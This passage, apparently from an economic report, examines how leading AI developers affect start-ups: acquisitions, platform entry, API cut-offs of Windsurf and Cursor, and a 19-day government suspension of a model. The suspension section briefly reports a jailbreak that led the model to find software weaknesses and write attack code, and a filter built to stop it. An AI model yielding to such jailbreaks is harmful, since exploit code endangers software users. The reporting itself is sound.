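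Barnett (2023) argues that regulators in the US and Europe have adopted both ideas on "meager support". In his view, the evidence consists of theoretical models and ambiguous findings from a small part of the pharmaceutical market. He warns that the new merger policies would make it significantly harder for large firms to buy start-ups. Eisfeld's simulation lends some support to this concern, since a ban on all purchases would remove the main way software investors get their money back. Barnett's description of the evidence is too dismissive now that Koski and colleagues have published results for hundreds of markets, although those results have serious weaknesses.

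### Purchases by AI developers

None of these studies covers purchases by OpenAI or Anthropic, and their data on purchases end by 2021. The technology giants they cover are only a rough guide to AI developers, because few rivals could threaten Google and Facebook when they bought companies, while the leading AI developers are still competing for the lead. If OpenAI buys a health start-up, Anthropic or Google may want one too, which could make the remaining health start-ups more valuable. In the opening example, a second large buyer would keep the price at 150 after the first had bought.

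OpenAI's purchase of Torch could also deter start-ups that worry about their access to its models. Another health start-up that rents those models now competes with its supplier in one more product. If it expects worse terms as a result, the purchase lowers the value of competing by more than it would if the start-up didn't depend on OpenAI's models.

Large firms have also hired start-ups' staff and licensed their technology without buying the companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI developer Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. It also licensed Inflection's models, in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. Inflection continued as an independent company and turned to business customers. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, as did Google with Character.AI in 2024 and the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025.

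Such deals, which Koski and colleagues call "quasi-mergers", can let a buyer avoid or shorten a merger review. But Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger it could examine, and then cleared it. American authorities are also notified of few ordinary purchases of start-ups. Eisfeld cites a Federal Trade Commission report that the five technology giants bought 618 companies between 2010 and 2019, 85% of them below the size that requires notification.

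A licence-and-hire deal changes the incentives of a start-up's staff and customers as well as its investors. Investors can get their money back through the licence fee, so for them it works much like a sale. The payout for an engineer who holds shares but doesn't get a job offer depends on how the company divides that fee. If engineers expect to be left out, start-ups will find it harder to recruit them.

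In the model of Kamepalli and colleagues, customers can wait instead of switching to a start-up because the better product will reach them through the merger. Microsoft, however, took Inflection's team and left the company with Pi, its chatbot. Customers who expect that kind of deal also have reason to avoid a start-up, but because its product may lose the people who maintain it.

These deals are also hard to study. Jin and colleagues counted only purchases of a controlling share, so a deal like Inflection's would not appear in their data, and a database might list the company as independent. Their comparison group was start-ups that stayed independent, so a future study using the same method could count an affected company as unaffected.

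The number of new firms may rise because generative AI makes companies cheaper to start. A founder who once needed five programmers may now need one. But a rise would not show whether purchases by dominant developers deter start-ups or attract them. Suppose AI raises the number of new firms in every field by 40%, while purchases reduce it by 15% in the fields where dominant developers buy. A field that had 100 new firms a year would then have 119, which is more than before but 21 fewer than the 140 it would have had without the purchases.

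To measure that loss, researchers would need to compare fields that AI made equally cheap to enter but where the large developers bought start-ups at different times. They would also need to include licence-and-hire deals and to separate start-ups that compete with the buyer from those that add to its products. Without that separation, they could mistake a boom in companies built to be sold for healthy competition.

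Acquisitions may reduce the variety of inventions even if they don't reduce the number. Jin and colleagues cite Wang (2018), who found that entrepreneurs tend to invent things close to the patents of likely buyers, especially when there are few such buyers. An AI start-up that hopes to sell itself to one of three model developers has a similar reason to build what those three would want to buy.

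## Do developers innovate less when the platform owner competes with them?

Instead of buying a start-up, a dominant firm can build a rival product. App developers call this "Sherlocking", because Apple once added the functions of Watson, an independent search app, to its own search tool, Sherlock. The note-taking start-up is in much the same position now that OpenAI sells clinical tools. Most of the evidence on how developers respond comes from Amazon's marketplace and phone app stores, where the platform's owner sets the rules and also sells products of its own.

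Developers who give up on one product often put the time into another. A fall in work on the threatened product can therefore mean that developers are innovating less, which slows progress overall, or that they have moved to other products, which mainly changes the problems they work on.

### The products Amazon chose

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, collected data on 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It competed with the original sellers by offering the same items, not copies it had designed.

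Amazon mostly picked products that were already doing well. The odds that Amazon would start selling a product were 25% higher if customers rated the product above four stars than if it had no ratings. Amazon tended to avoid products that needed a lot of work from sellers, and the odds fell by about 10% for each extra customer question that sellers answered per month. Amazon might have found the same products without looking at sellers' sales, but interviews by the journalist Brad Stone with current and former executives suggest that it used the marketplace to see which products would sell.

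To measure the consequences, Zhu and Liu matched each of these products with a similar one that Amazon had left alone. Customers paid $1.84 less for shipping on average, and the products rose in the sales rankings. But sellers who now faced Amazon reduced the number of products they listed by 24.1% relative to other sellers, and they became slightly less likely to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service.

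This is a large response but weak evidence about innovation, because most of these sellers were choosing goods to stock, not inventing them. A seller who listed fewer products on Amazon may have listed more on eBay, which the data don't cover.

### Google Photos and the attention it brought

Google released Photos, a free app for storing, sorting and editing pictures, in May 2015. Many independent apps already did these things. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) compares 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the launch. It counts an update as major if the developer's release notes used words such as "new" or "feature".

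A photography app's chance of receiving a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to entertainment apps. The sample averages imply a rise from about 1% to nearly 11%.

Developers might have been racing to keep up with Google, or Google might have drawn more people to photography apps. If developers were racing, photography apps' star ratings should have fallen, and the apps whose ratings fell most should have been the most likely to add features. Foerderer and colleagues found neither pattern. Photography apps did get more reviews, which bring developers customers and ideas. When the researchers accounted for each app's extra reviews, the gap between the two groups after the launch shrank from 7.1 to 4.5 points, so attention seems to explain about a third of it. The share may be smaller, because the updates may have prompted some of those reviews. The published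 version, by Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), adds that the attention effect was strongest for larger developers with a wider range of apps.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size, because a tenfold rise in three months is a lot for one free app to cause. The months after the launch were June to August, when many people take holiday photographs, so a comparison that starts in March can't separate a seasonal rise from the launch's effect.

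### Moving to safer ground

Developers may react before the platform owner starts competing with them. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) treats Apple's launches as a warning to Android developers that Google might enter the same markets. It identifies 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple entered a type of app on its own phones. Google entered 84% of the same markets, and Apple was first in 80% of those. These figures imply that when Apple entered first, Google followed about four times in five.

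Wen and Zhu then studied three of Apple's entries that Google had not yet matched: flashlights, podcast players and Guided Access, a feature that locks a phone to a single app. Compared with unaffected developers in the same categories, Android developers threatened by Google's entry reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%. But they updated their other apps 4% more and introduced 3% to 10% more new apps.

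Whether a developer innovates less overall depends on how much else it has to work on. Suppose each app normally gets ten updates a year. A developer with one threatened app and four others makes about 0.5 fewer updates to the threatened app and 1.6 more across the other four, for a net gain of 1.1. A developer whose only app is threatened makes 0.5 fewer updates unless it starts something new. *Competing with the platform* (2024), a study of developers' responses to Apple's Files app, draws a similar distinction between generalists, who can shift their effort easily, and specialists, who concentrate on defending their position on the platform that the owner has entered.

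Developers whose threatened apps were already popular increased innovation on those apps by 7.8% and on their other apps by 15%, unlike the average developer. Wen and Zhu suggest that these developers wanted to be strong rivals if Google stayed out and attractive to buy if it entered the market. The hope of being bought may therefore encourage some innovation that the fear of competition would otherwise prevent.

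The lost work may not have been worth much. Android already had many flashlight apps that did nearly the same thing, and a programmer who moves to another field may do more good there. But the new field may also be less profitable, which is why Wen and Zhu call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. Flashlight apps are also easy to abandon. A company that has spent two years getting a medical tool into hospitals would find it much harder to move.

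### Twenty-three entries by Apple

A study of one launch can't show whether that launch was typical. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) examines 23 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple released an app or a built-in phone feature that competed with independent apps. Leyden used a language model to find apps with similar descriptions, and compared the iPhone apps with similar Android apps for nine months before and after each release.

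On average, about 25% of apps were updated each month both before and after Apple entered. Update rates had a statistically significant rise in three markets and a significant fall in none. With 23 markets and the loose standard of significance that Leyden used, chance alone would produce two or three significant results. Apps gained new ratings 26% faster after Apple entered, which fits the idea that an owner's entry attracts customers to the whole category. The average star ratings of apps most similar to Apple's fell, while those of less similar apps rose slightly.

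Leyden's estimates are too imprecise to firmly support his conclusion that many markets are largely unharmed. Updates could have fallen or risen by up to 9%, and the number of new apps by up to about a quarter. He also counts a bug fix the same as a major new feature, so developers could have become less ambitious without updating less often.

Developers clearly did change how they charged. The share of free apps fell by almost ten percentage points. It fell by 16.5 points where Apple built the feature into the phone's operating system, but by only 1.6 points where Apple released a separate app that people could ignore. However, the largest price rises seem to come from three features in one September 2017 software release, which also redesigned the App Store. The redesign could explain part of the difference.

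| Study | What the owner did | How long researchers followed it | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Liu | Amazon sold the same goods as its sellers | Up to 10 months | Listed 24% fewer products on Amazon |
| Foerderer and colleagues | Google launched Photos | 3 months | Made many more major updates |
| Wen and Zhu | Apple's launches made entry by Google likely | Before Google entered | Did less on threatened apps and more on others |
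| Leyden | Apple entered 23 app markets | 9 months | Updated as often as before, but charged more often |

Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023), in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, found that Apple's own apps helped independent developers and encouraged innovation, while Google's apps on Android had a negative effect.

None of these studies follows developers for much longer than a year after the platform owner's move, so they provide little evidence about people who would have started a company three years later but chose another career.

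### Promises and open doors

An owner that needs outside developers has a reason to reassure them. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, studied Intel, whose processors are useful only with other companies' software and devices. Intel believed it lacked the ability to enter every such market itself, so it had to encourage others to. Those companies had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested.

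Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to make its good intentions towards partners believable. A company can do this, for example, by having a division that doesn't depend on sales of competing products help its partners. Outsiders can see this arrangement, and managers can't reverse it as quickly as they can change their minds. Zhu and Liu report that Intel competed directly only when a partner's product contained new interfaces, the connections through which other products work with the platform. They think Amazon has less need for such restraint because its sellers usually invest little in any one product, and some will keep joining even if they expect to profit only for a short time.

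Owners can also encourage innovation through how they open a platform. Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. He separated giving independent hardware makers access to a system from giving up control over the system itself. Greater access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control as well added a further gain about a tenth as large. Bell's transistor licences worked similarly. Both cases suggest that an owner can keep control of a platform and still attract much invention, as long as outsiders trust the terms.

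### Cancelled projects and moved ones

A short calculation connects these findings. Suppose a product costs 60 to develop. It earns 100 if the platform owner stays out and 30 if the owner enters. If $p$ is the chance of entry, the developer goes ahead when

$$100(1-p) + 30p > 60, \quad \text{so} \quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

At a 70% chance of entry, the developer drops the project. Three things could change that:

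- **The owner's entry enlarges the market.** If it brings in enough customers for the developer to earn 70 even after entry, the project pays whatever the chance of entry. Google Photos may have worked this way.
- **The developer can work on something else.** In a field with a 20% chance of entry, the same effort earns 86 on average, so the developer moves there, as many Android developers did.
- **The owner makes a believable promise.** If it cuts the chance of entry to 40%, the original project earns 72 on average and goes ahead. Intel wanted its partners to reason like this.

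### How AI models differ from app stores

A general-purpose AI model makes the second of these escapes less dependable. Amazon began selling only 3% of the products within ten months, and Intel knew it couldn't enter every market. But an improved AI model might draft clinical notes, check contracts and process expense claims all at once, and every customer gets the new abilities without installing anything, much as iPhone owners get a built-in feature. If the chance of entry rises above 57% in every field a developer could move to, innovation that would have been redirected is lost instead.

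But besides a tool that does the task, a hospital needs links to its records system, staff training and somebody to call when a note is wrong. Amazon avoided competing with sellers on products that required this kind of effort, and similar work may protect specialised AI firms. It hasn't kept OpenAI out of healthcare, but it may limit how many hospitals switch to OpenAI's products.

A model's owner also learns which uses are growing. It can see how many requests each API customer sends and, depending on the contract, may also see what the requests contain. If owners choose their markets as Amazon did, start-ups will pay to find out what people want and lose part of the reward when they succeed. Zhu and Liu advise sellers to offer many products that sell modestly, or products that take a lot of work to sell. AI founders who took that advice would spread into more niches, which would increase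 variety but leave the largest markets to the model owners.

Developers can switch platforms more easily in AI than in phone apps. The note-taking start-up can move to another company's model and keep its hospital customers, whereas an iPhone developer can't take its users to Android. This gives the model's owner less reason to cut the start-up off or slow its service, but it doesn't protect the start-up from the owner's competing product. Apple's translation app doesn't run on Android phones, so an independent translation app still has customers there whom Apple can't reach. ChatGPT for Healthcare, however, competes with every note-taking tool, whichever model the tool runs on.

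A platform owner's promise not to compete with developers may also be harder to believe in AI. Intel's promise rested on its inability to make everything itself, and that limit weakens for an AI developer as its models take over more of an application's work. OpenAI already competes with partners such as Abridge, and Anthropic bars its customers from building competing products without barring itself from competing with them. An owner could promise to stay out of a field for several years and accept a contractual penalty if it enters, but it would be giving up a market whose size nobody yet knows.

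Model owners have pushed furthest into coding. Menlo Ventures' estimates imply that other firms' share of that market fell from more than three-quarters to under a third in a year, even as their sales nearly tripled. The owners' gains therefore seem to have come more from growth in the market than from taking other firms' existing sales.

Spending doesn't measure how many new features or firms appeared, and better models would have enlarged the market even if their owners had sold no coding tools. A comparison group is also hard to find. Leyden could use Android apps because Apple's entries didn't compete with them, but Anthropic's coding agent competes with tools built on any company's model. Researchers could instead compare coding tools by how closely they resemble the agent. They would also have to track what the tools' makers built next, or they would count a team that switched from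 code-writing tools to testing tools as a loss.

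## What have AI companies done with their power over access, and what did it cost?

The most public cases of model owners cutting off customers have also involved coding tools. Anthropic cut off a customer in 2025, and OpenAI set out to do the same in 2026, each after a rival had bought the customer or seemed about to.

### Windsurf and the sale that never happened

Windsurf made a code editor that let programmers ask a rented AI model to write or change their code. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf for up to $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew almost all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

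Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons: it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm other companies too. Windsurf's editor also competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

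The shortage was real and it lasted. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. The shortage explains why Anthropic had to turn somebody away, but it chose Windsurf because of who might soon own it.

Windsurf sent some requests through other companies that run Claude, and stopped offering the affected models to free and trial users. Programmers could still use them by entering an access key from their own Anthropic account. Windsurf also offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute at three-quarters of the usual price. VentureBeat counts the loss of Claude among the company's most damaging setbacks in a few months when its product became unstable and several partners reportedly backed away.

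OpenAI's purchase then fell through, partly because its agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. On 11 July Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire the founders and part of the research team and license the technology. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Data Phoenix reported that the remaining business had $82 million in annual revenue and hundreds of thousands of daily users, and that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. Anthropic had cut Windsurf off for about six weeks over the planned sale to OpenAI.

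Windsurf survived as a product, which Cognition renamed Devin Desktop in June 2026. Programmers can now run other makers' agents in it beside Devin, according to Cognition's *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering*. In December, Cognition (2026) announced a valuation of $78 billion, up from about $4 billion when it bought Windsurf, and said its annual revenue rate had risen from nearly $900 million to over $1.4 billion since September. It has also developed several versions of its own models from Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to 智东西's *再融200亿！全球最贵AI编程独角兽诞生，三华人创业，超越Cursor* (2026).

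These figures are weak evidence that the cut-off was harmless. Devin may account for most of Cognition's growth. Windsurf's founders left for Google, and nobody outside the company can say how much losing Claude influenced them. Windsurf's new chief executive said in July 2025 that sales to businesses were still doubling every quarter, but he was announcing the company's sale at the time.

Such a cut-off can also lower the price founders get for their company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding start-up is worth 100 to a buyer that can keep offering every leading model in it, and 70 if one supplier will leave. A model developer that expects its rival to pull out will bid up to 70, while a buyer like Cognition, which the supplier is willing to serve, will bid up to 100. The start-up is then more likely to end up with an independent company, which is good for variety. But if only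 model developers want to buy, the lower sale price attracts fewer founders.

### Cursor and SpaceX

Cursor, Windsurf's main independent rival, also let programmers choose among many companies' models. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had earlier absorbed xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November, and that its next model, Astra, would not be available to Cursor at all.

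OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited two other companies that Elon Musk controls. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms in connection with distillation (training one model on another's answers). The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner, so it couldn't wait to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks.

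Neither breach was Cursor's, but a coding tool that passes requests to an OpenAI model receives a huge number of that model's answers, and Cursor's new owner trains models. The two companies had already released a model together, Grok 4.5, in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI therefore had a specific reason to worry that its models' answers might be used for training. It also had commercial reasons to want Cursor weaker, since it sells its own coding agent and had spent much of the year fighting a lawsuit that Musk eventually lost.

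Cursor said that OpenAI's models carried only 5% of its traffic, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Cut Cursor's Access Over Just 5% of Its Usage* (2026). Cursor had reason to play down the loss, and an average can hide the users most affected. If one programmer in ten sent half of their requests to OpenAI's models and the rest sent none, the total would also be 5%, but that tenth would have had to change how they work or keep the models by supplying their own access keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices.

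The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the limits on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited technical work by both companies for making it possible. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. So the main harm to Cursor's customers was probably a wait of up to three months for OpenAI's newest models.

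The agreement suggests that OpenAI could protect its models without refusing to supply them. The threat may still have been useful, because SpaceX might not have accepted the new limits without it.

### Contracts that forbid rival models

OpenAI noted that the terms xAI broke resemble xAI's own. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers to use its service to train competing models or build competing products. In January 2026, Anthropic barred xAI's developers from using Claude, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, which found it ironic that Anthropic was renting much of xAI's computing capacity by May.

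A developer can defend a ban on training rival models fairly strongly as a way to protect its profits, since a competitor could otherwise copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. A ban on competing products is harder to justify this way, because a company whose note-taking tool competes with ChatGPT for Healthcare, for example, gets only the answers it paid for.

The ban on training also covers uses that hardly threaten the owner. A company building a small, cheap model to complete lines of code might want to train it on a stronger model's answers, and the leading suppliers' terms could forbid this even though nobody would buy the small model instead of Claude. Companies usually avoid this restriction by starting from an open-weight model, as Cognition did with Kimi K3. Open-weight models therefore matter more to American start-ups than you would expect from their small share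 of business spending.

These clauses are also hard to enforce precisely, because once an answer leaves the owner's computers, the owner can't see whether the customer reads it or trains on it. The simplest remedy is to cut off the whole account, which penalizes every user of the customer's product.

### The order that took away Claude Fable 5

The US government has used this control too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its strongest model for general use, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

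The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The administration's evidence came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use one.

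Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a fair and transparent legal process. It later tested the technique on its own models and its rivals'. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried could write the same attack code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test.

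The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days, in a slightly more restrictive form. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

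The order reached everyone so quickly because a single company ran the model. A letter could not have had the same effect on an open-weight model that thousands of hospitals and firms had already downloaded. Whether that counts in favour of concentrated control depends on how good the government's evidence is and how dangerous the model is, and here the danger seems to have been small.

Security specialists complained the most. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, told the government that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend software. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, says that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers learned to do the same, and that the ban left them less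 time to do so. Nobody has measured how much the ban set defenders back.

### What programmers lost in 19 days

The suspension suddenly cut off access to one model for reasons unrelated to how its users were doing, a rare event for researchers to study. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used it to estimate how much the stronger model had helped programmers.

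Programmers store and share code on GitHub, where a proposed change is called a pull request and accepting it into the project is called merging. Claude Code can add a line to the change that names the model it used. Hua compared 297 developers who had named Fable 5 during the three days before the suspension with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

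Hua's difference-in-differences estimate uses the suspension as the baseline. If $\beta_1$ is the change in the gap between the two groups in the three days before the suspension, relative to the gap during it, and $\beta_3$ is the same for the two weeks after access returned, then

$$\text{effect of access} = \frac{\beta_1 + \beta_3}{2}$$

Using both periods helps because another change in June could distort both comparisons only if it started and stopped on the same dates as the suspension.

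Developers almost completely stopped using Fable 5 while it was suspended. Among its users, 82% of pull requests named the model before the suspension and 0.9% did during it, when about three-quarters named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 came back, only 27% named it, perhaps partly because Anthropic at first limited how much subscribers could use it.

| Outcome | Change with the stronger model | 95% interval |
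|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days, with access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| The same, for each pull request that actually used Fable 5 | +2.7 points | −2.6 to +8.0 |
| Merged within seven days, after five other model upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Pull requests merged per week, after six upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

The second row is larger because developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had access. Its use was about 54 percentage points higher with access than without, so Hua divided the first estimate by 0.54. The last two rows come from developers who chose to switch to a newer Claude model at other times in 2026, so they are weaker evidence of causation but cover more people. None of the four changes is statistically significant.

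Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 by 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, so the result is surprising. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. This is plausible, since the developers opened about as many pull requests per day during the suspension (5.0) as before the release (4.8).

Still, the outcome had little room to improve. These developers already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week before Fable 5 existed, so a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. An effect of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would mean that Fable 5 got more than half of the remaining pull requests merged within a week. Hua also found no difference in merging within an hour, which only about three-quarters of pull requests achieved, but that estimate could be off by almost six points in either direction.

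A merge is also a weak sign of quality in these data. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median time from proposal to merge was under half an hour. So merges mostly reflect whether programmers were satisfied with their own work. If Fable 5 wrote code that was easier to maintain or caught a subtle mistake, merges might not show it, because a hurried author might have merged a worse version too.

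Another problem with the sample is that only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code name the model in their description. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who were active during the suspension, 84 opened a pull request with a line crediting Claude. When Hua repeated the analysis on all the developers' pull requests, the estimate was 0.5 points, but Fable 5 had written few of those. One variant, which gave every developer equal weight, did show a significant gain of 3.6 points.

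The study's circumstances limit what it shows about downstream innovation. The developers had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it, and the same company offered a close substitute inside the same tool. Nobody had yet built a product around Fable 5 or spent months testing one. The study is therefore good evidence that losing the newest model for a few weeks does little harm to ordinary programming, but it doesn't show what happens when a company loses its supplier.

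Studies of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 come closer to that, because they compare having an AI tool with having none. Hua summarises one that compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found no change in experienced developers' overall output. But AI tools were much weaker in 2023 and far fewer people had organised their work around them, so the same ban would probably do more harm today. Hua also cites research that found gains from better models. Contributions to open-source Python software rose after an upgrade to GitHub's coding assistant in 2022, and in an experiment with assigned tasks, each year of progress in models cut the time needed by about 8%.

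### Should owners have to serve everyone?

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, propose regulating leading models as governments once regulated railways and telephone lines. Owners would be barred from favouring their own products in price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy those customers' products. They say that nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake of the start-up programme Y Combinator were building on AI, and that nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their main example of abuse is Windsurf, though they don't mention that it got its access back.

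Their rule would have barred Kaplan's first reason for cutting off Windsurf. It would have restricted his second, a shortage of computing power, less, because an owner without enough of it can't fully serve everyone. A rule could require the owner to spread the shortage evenly, including across its own products, but some customers would then get slower service so that Windsurf could keep its share.

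It is less clear whether the rule would have helped Cursor. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to ban "unjust" discrimination, and most people would accept that a supplier may drop a customer who breaks its contract. OpenAI, however, relied on breaches by other companies with the same owner as Cursor. If a regulator accepted that reason, suppliers could often find a similar one. If it didn't, OpenAI would have had to keep supplying a company it had grounds to distrust, and could have acted only after SpaceX had trained on its models' answers.

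The usual objection to forced access, that it discourages investment in the next model, is weaker against this equal-pricing proposal than against free access, because the owner could still charge whatever the market would bear. But equal prices are easy to get around. Suppose an owner charges every coding tool 10 per user for a model that costs 2 per user to run. Its own tool sells for 12 per user and has other costs of 5. On paper that tool loses 3 per user, but the 10 goes to its own company, so the owner as a whole earns 5 per user. An independent tool with the same price and costs loses 3 per user and has no such income to offset it. Regulators would have to examine the owner's accounts to check whether its product could survive on the terms it offers to others.

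Owners might also respond by offering less access. Farrell and Weiser listed the fear of being unable to close a platform again as one reason owners never open one. If selling a model through an API created a duty to serve everyone, a developer could keep its best model for its own products, so a rule that covered only models already on sale could leave start-ups worse off than they are now.

Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, so that it can detect jailbreaks. That need not conflict with a ban on AI companies copying their customers' products, provided the company keeps its safety staff's records away from its product teams. Restricting a dangerous model to approved users, as when Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, is harder to reconcile with equal access because it deliberately treats customers differently. An exception for safety would give owners an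 excuse to refuse access that outsiders can't easily check.

European law already contains much of what Ramzanali and Wheeler want. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest online platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Europe's rules on switching cloud suppliers don't help a customer whose supplier drops it, because they only protect customers who leave, as Constantin points out. A European start-up in Windsurf's situation would probably have to argue that its supplier had abused a dominant position, which is hard to prove when two or three others sell models nearly as good.

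The evidence so far supports a narrower rule better than a full duty to supply. The rule could require model owners to give several months' notice before cutting off access, state their reason, and keep serving existing products in the meantime, with exceptions for urgent security threats and proven breaches by the customer itself. The burden seems manageable, since OpenAI roughly did this for Cursor's existing models, whereas Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week. Owners would keep most of the reward for building models. The rule would not address slow service or unequal prices, which nobody has measured well yet.

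### Who can absorb a cut-off

Notice matters so much because switching models takes time. A coding tool that already offers several models can move its users in days, but the note-taking start-up may have to repeat a six-month hospital trial with the new model. If switching takes $w$ weeks and the owner gives $n$ weeks' notice, the start-up has no approved product for $w - n$ weeks, or has no gap if $n \geq w$.

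| | Weeks needed to switch | Gap after one week's notice | Gap after eleven weeks' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical note-taking tool | 26 | 25 | 15 |

The start-up can avoid the gap by running a second trial in advance. If that trial costs $100,000, a company that earns $40,000 a week should find it worth paying for when the chance of a cut-off is above 10%, because a 25-week gap would lose it $1 million. A company that earns $4,000 a week would lose only $100,000, so the trial isn't worth paying for unless the gap would also put it out of business. Multi-homing protects large customers much better than small ones, even though small ones are less likely to survive a cut-off.

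The reassuring cases of Windsurf and Cursor may not be typical. Both companies sold coding tools, where several suppliers compete and switching is easy, and both had buyers willing to pay billions. A two-person company that loses its account rarely makes the news, and a study of cut-offs would not count founders who chose another field because they feared losing access.

A second supplier also helps only if the same decision doesn't affect both suppliers. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI was limiting its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request. Paying two American companies didn't protect a customer that needed the best models during those weeks. The customer could fall back on older models, as Hua's programmers did, or on an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

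## Does control of the strongest models change the pace and variety of research done with AI?

Programmers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days could use a model almost as good. Scientists outside the leading companies face a different gap, because those companies do research with models that nobody else can use yet. The gap is clearest in mathematics, where companies published hundreds of results from unreleased models in 2026.

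### Research by unreleased models

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. The system used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem as Researchers Question* (2026), which is about a century of work for one agent if all of them ran throughout. Few mathematics departments could pay for the computing, which cost OpenAI millions of dollars according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

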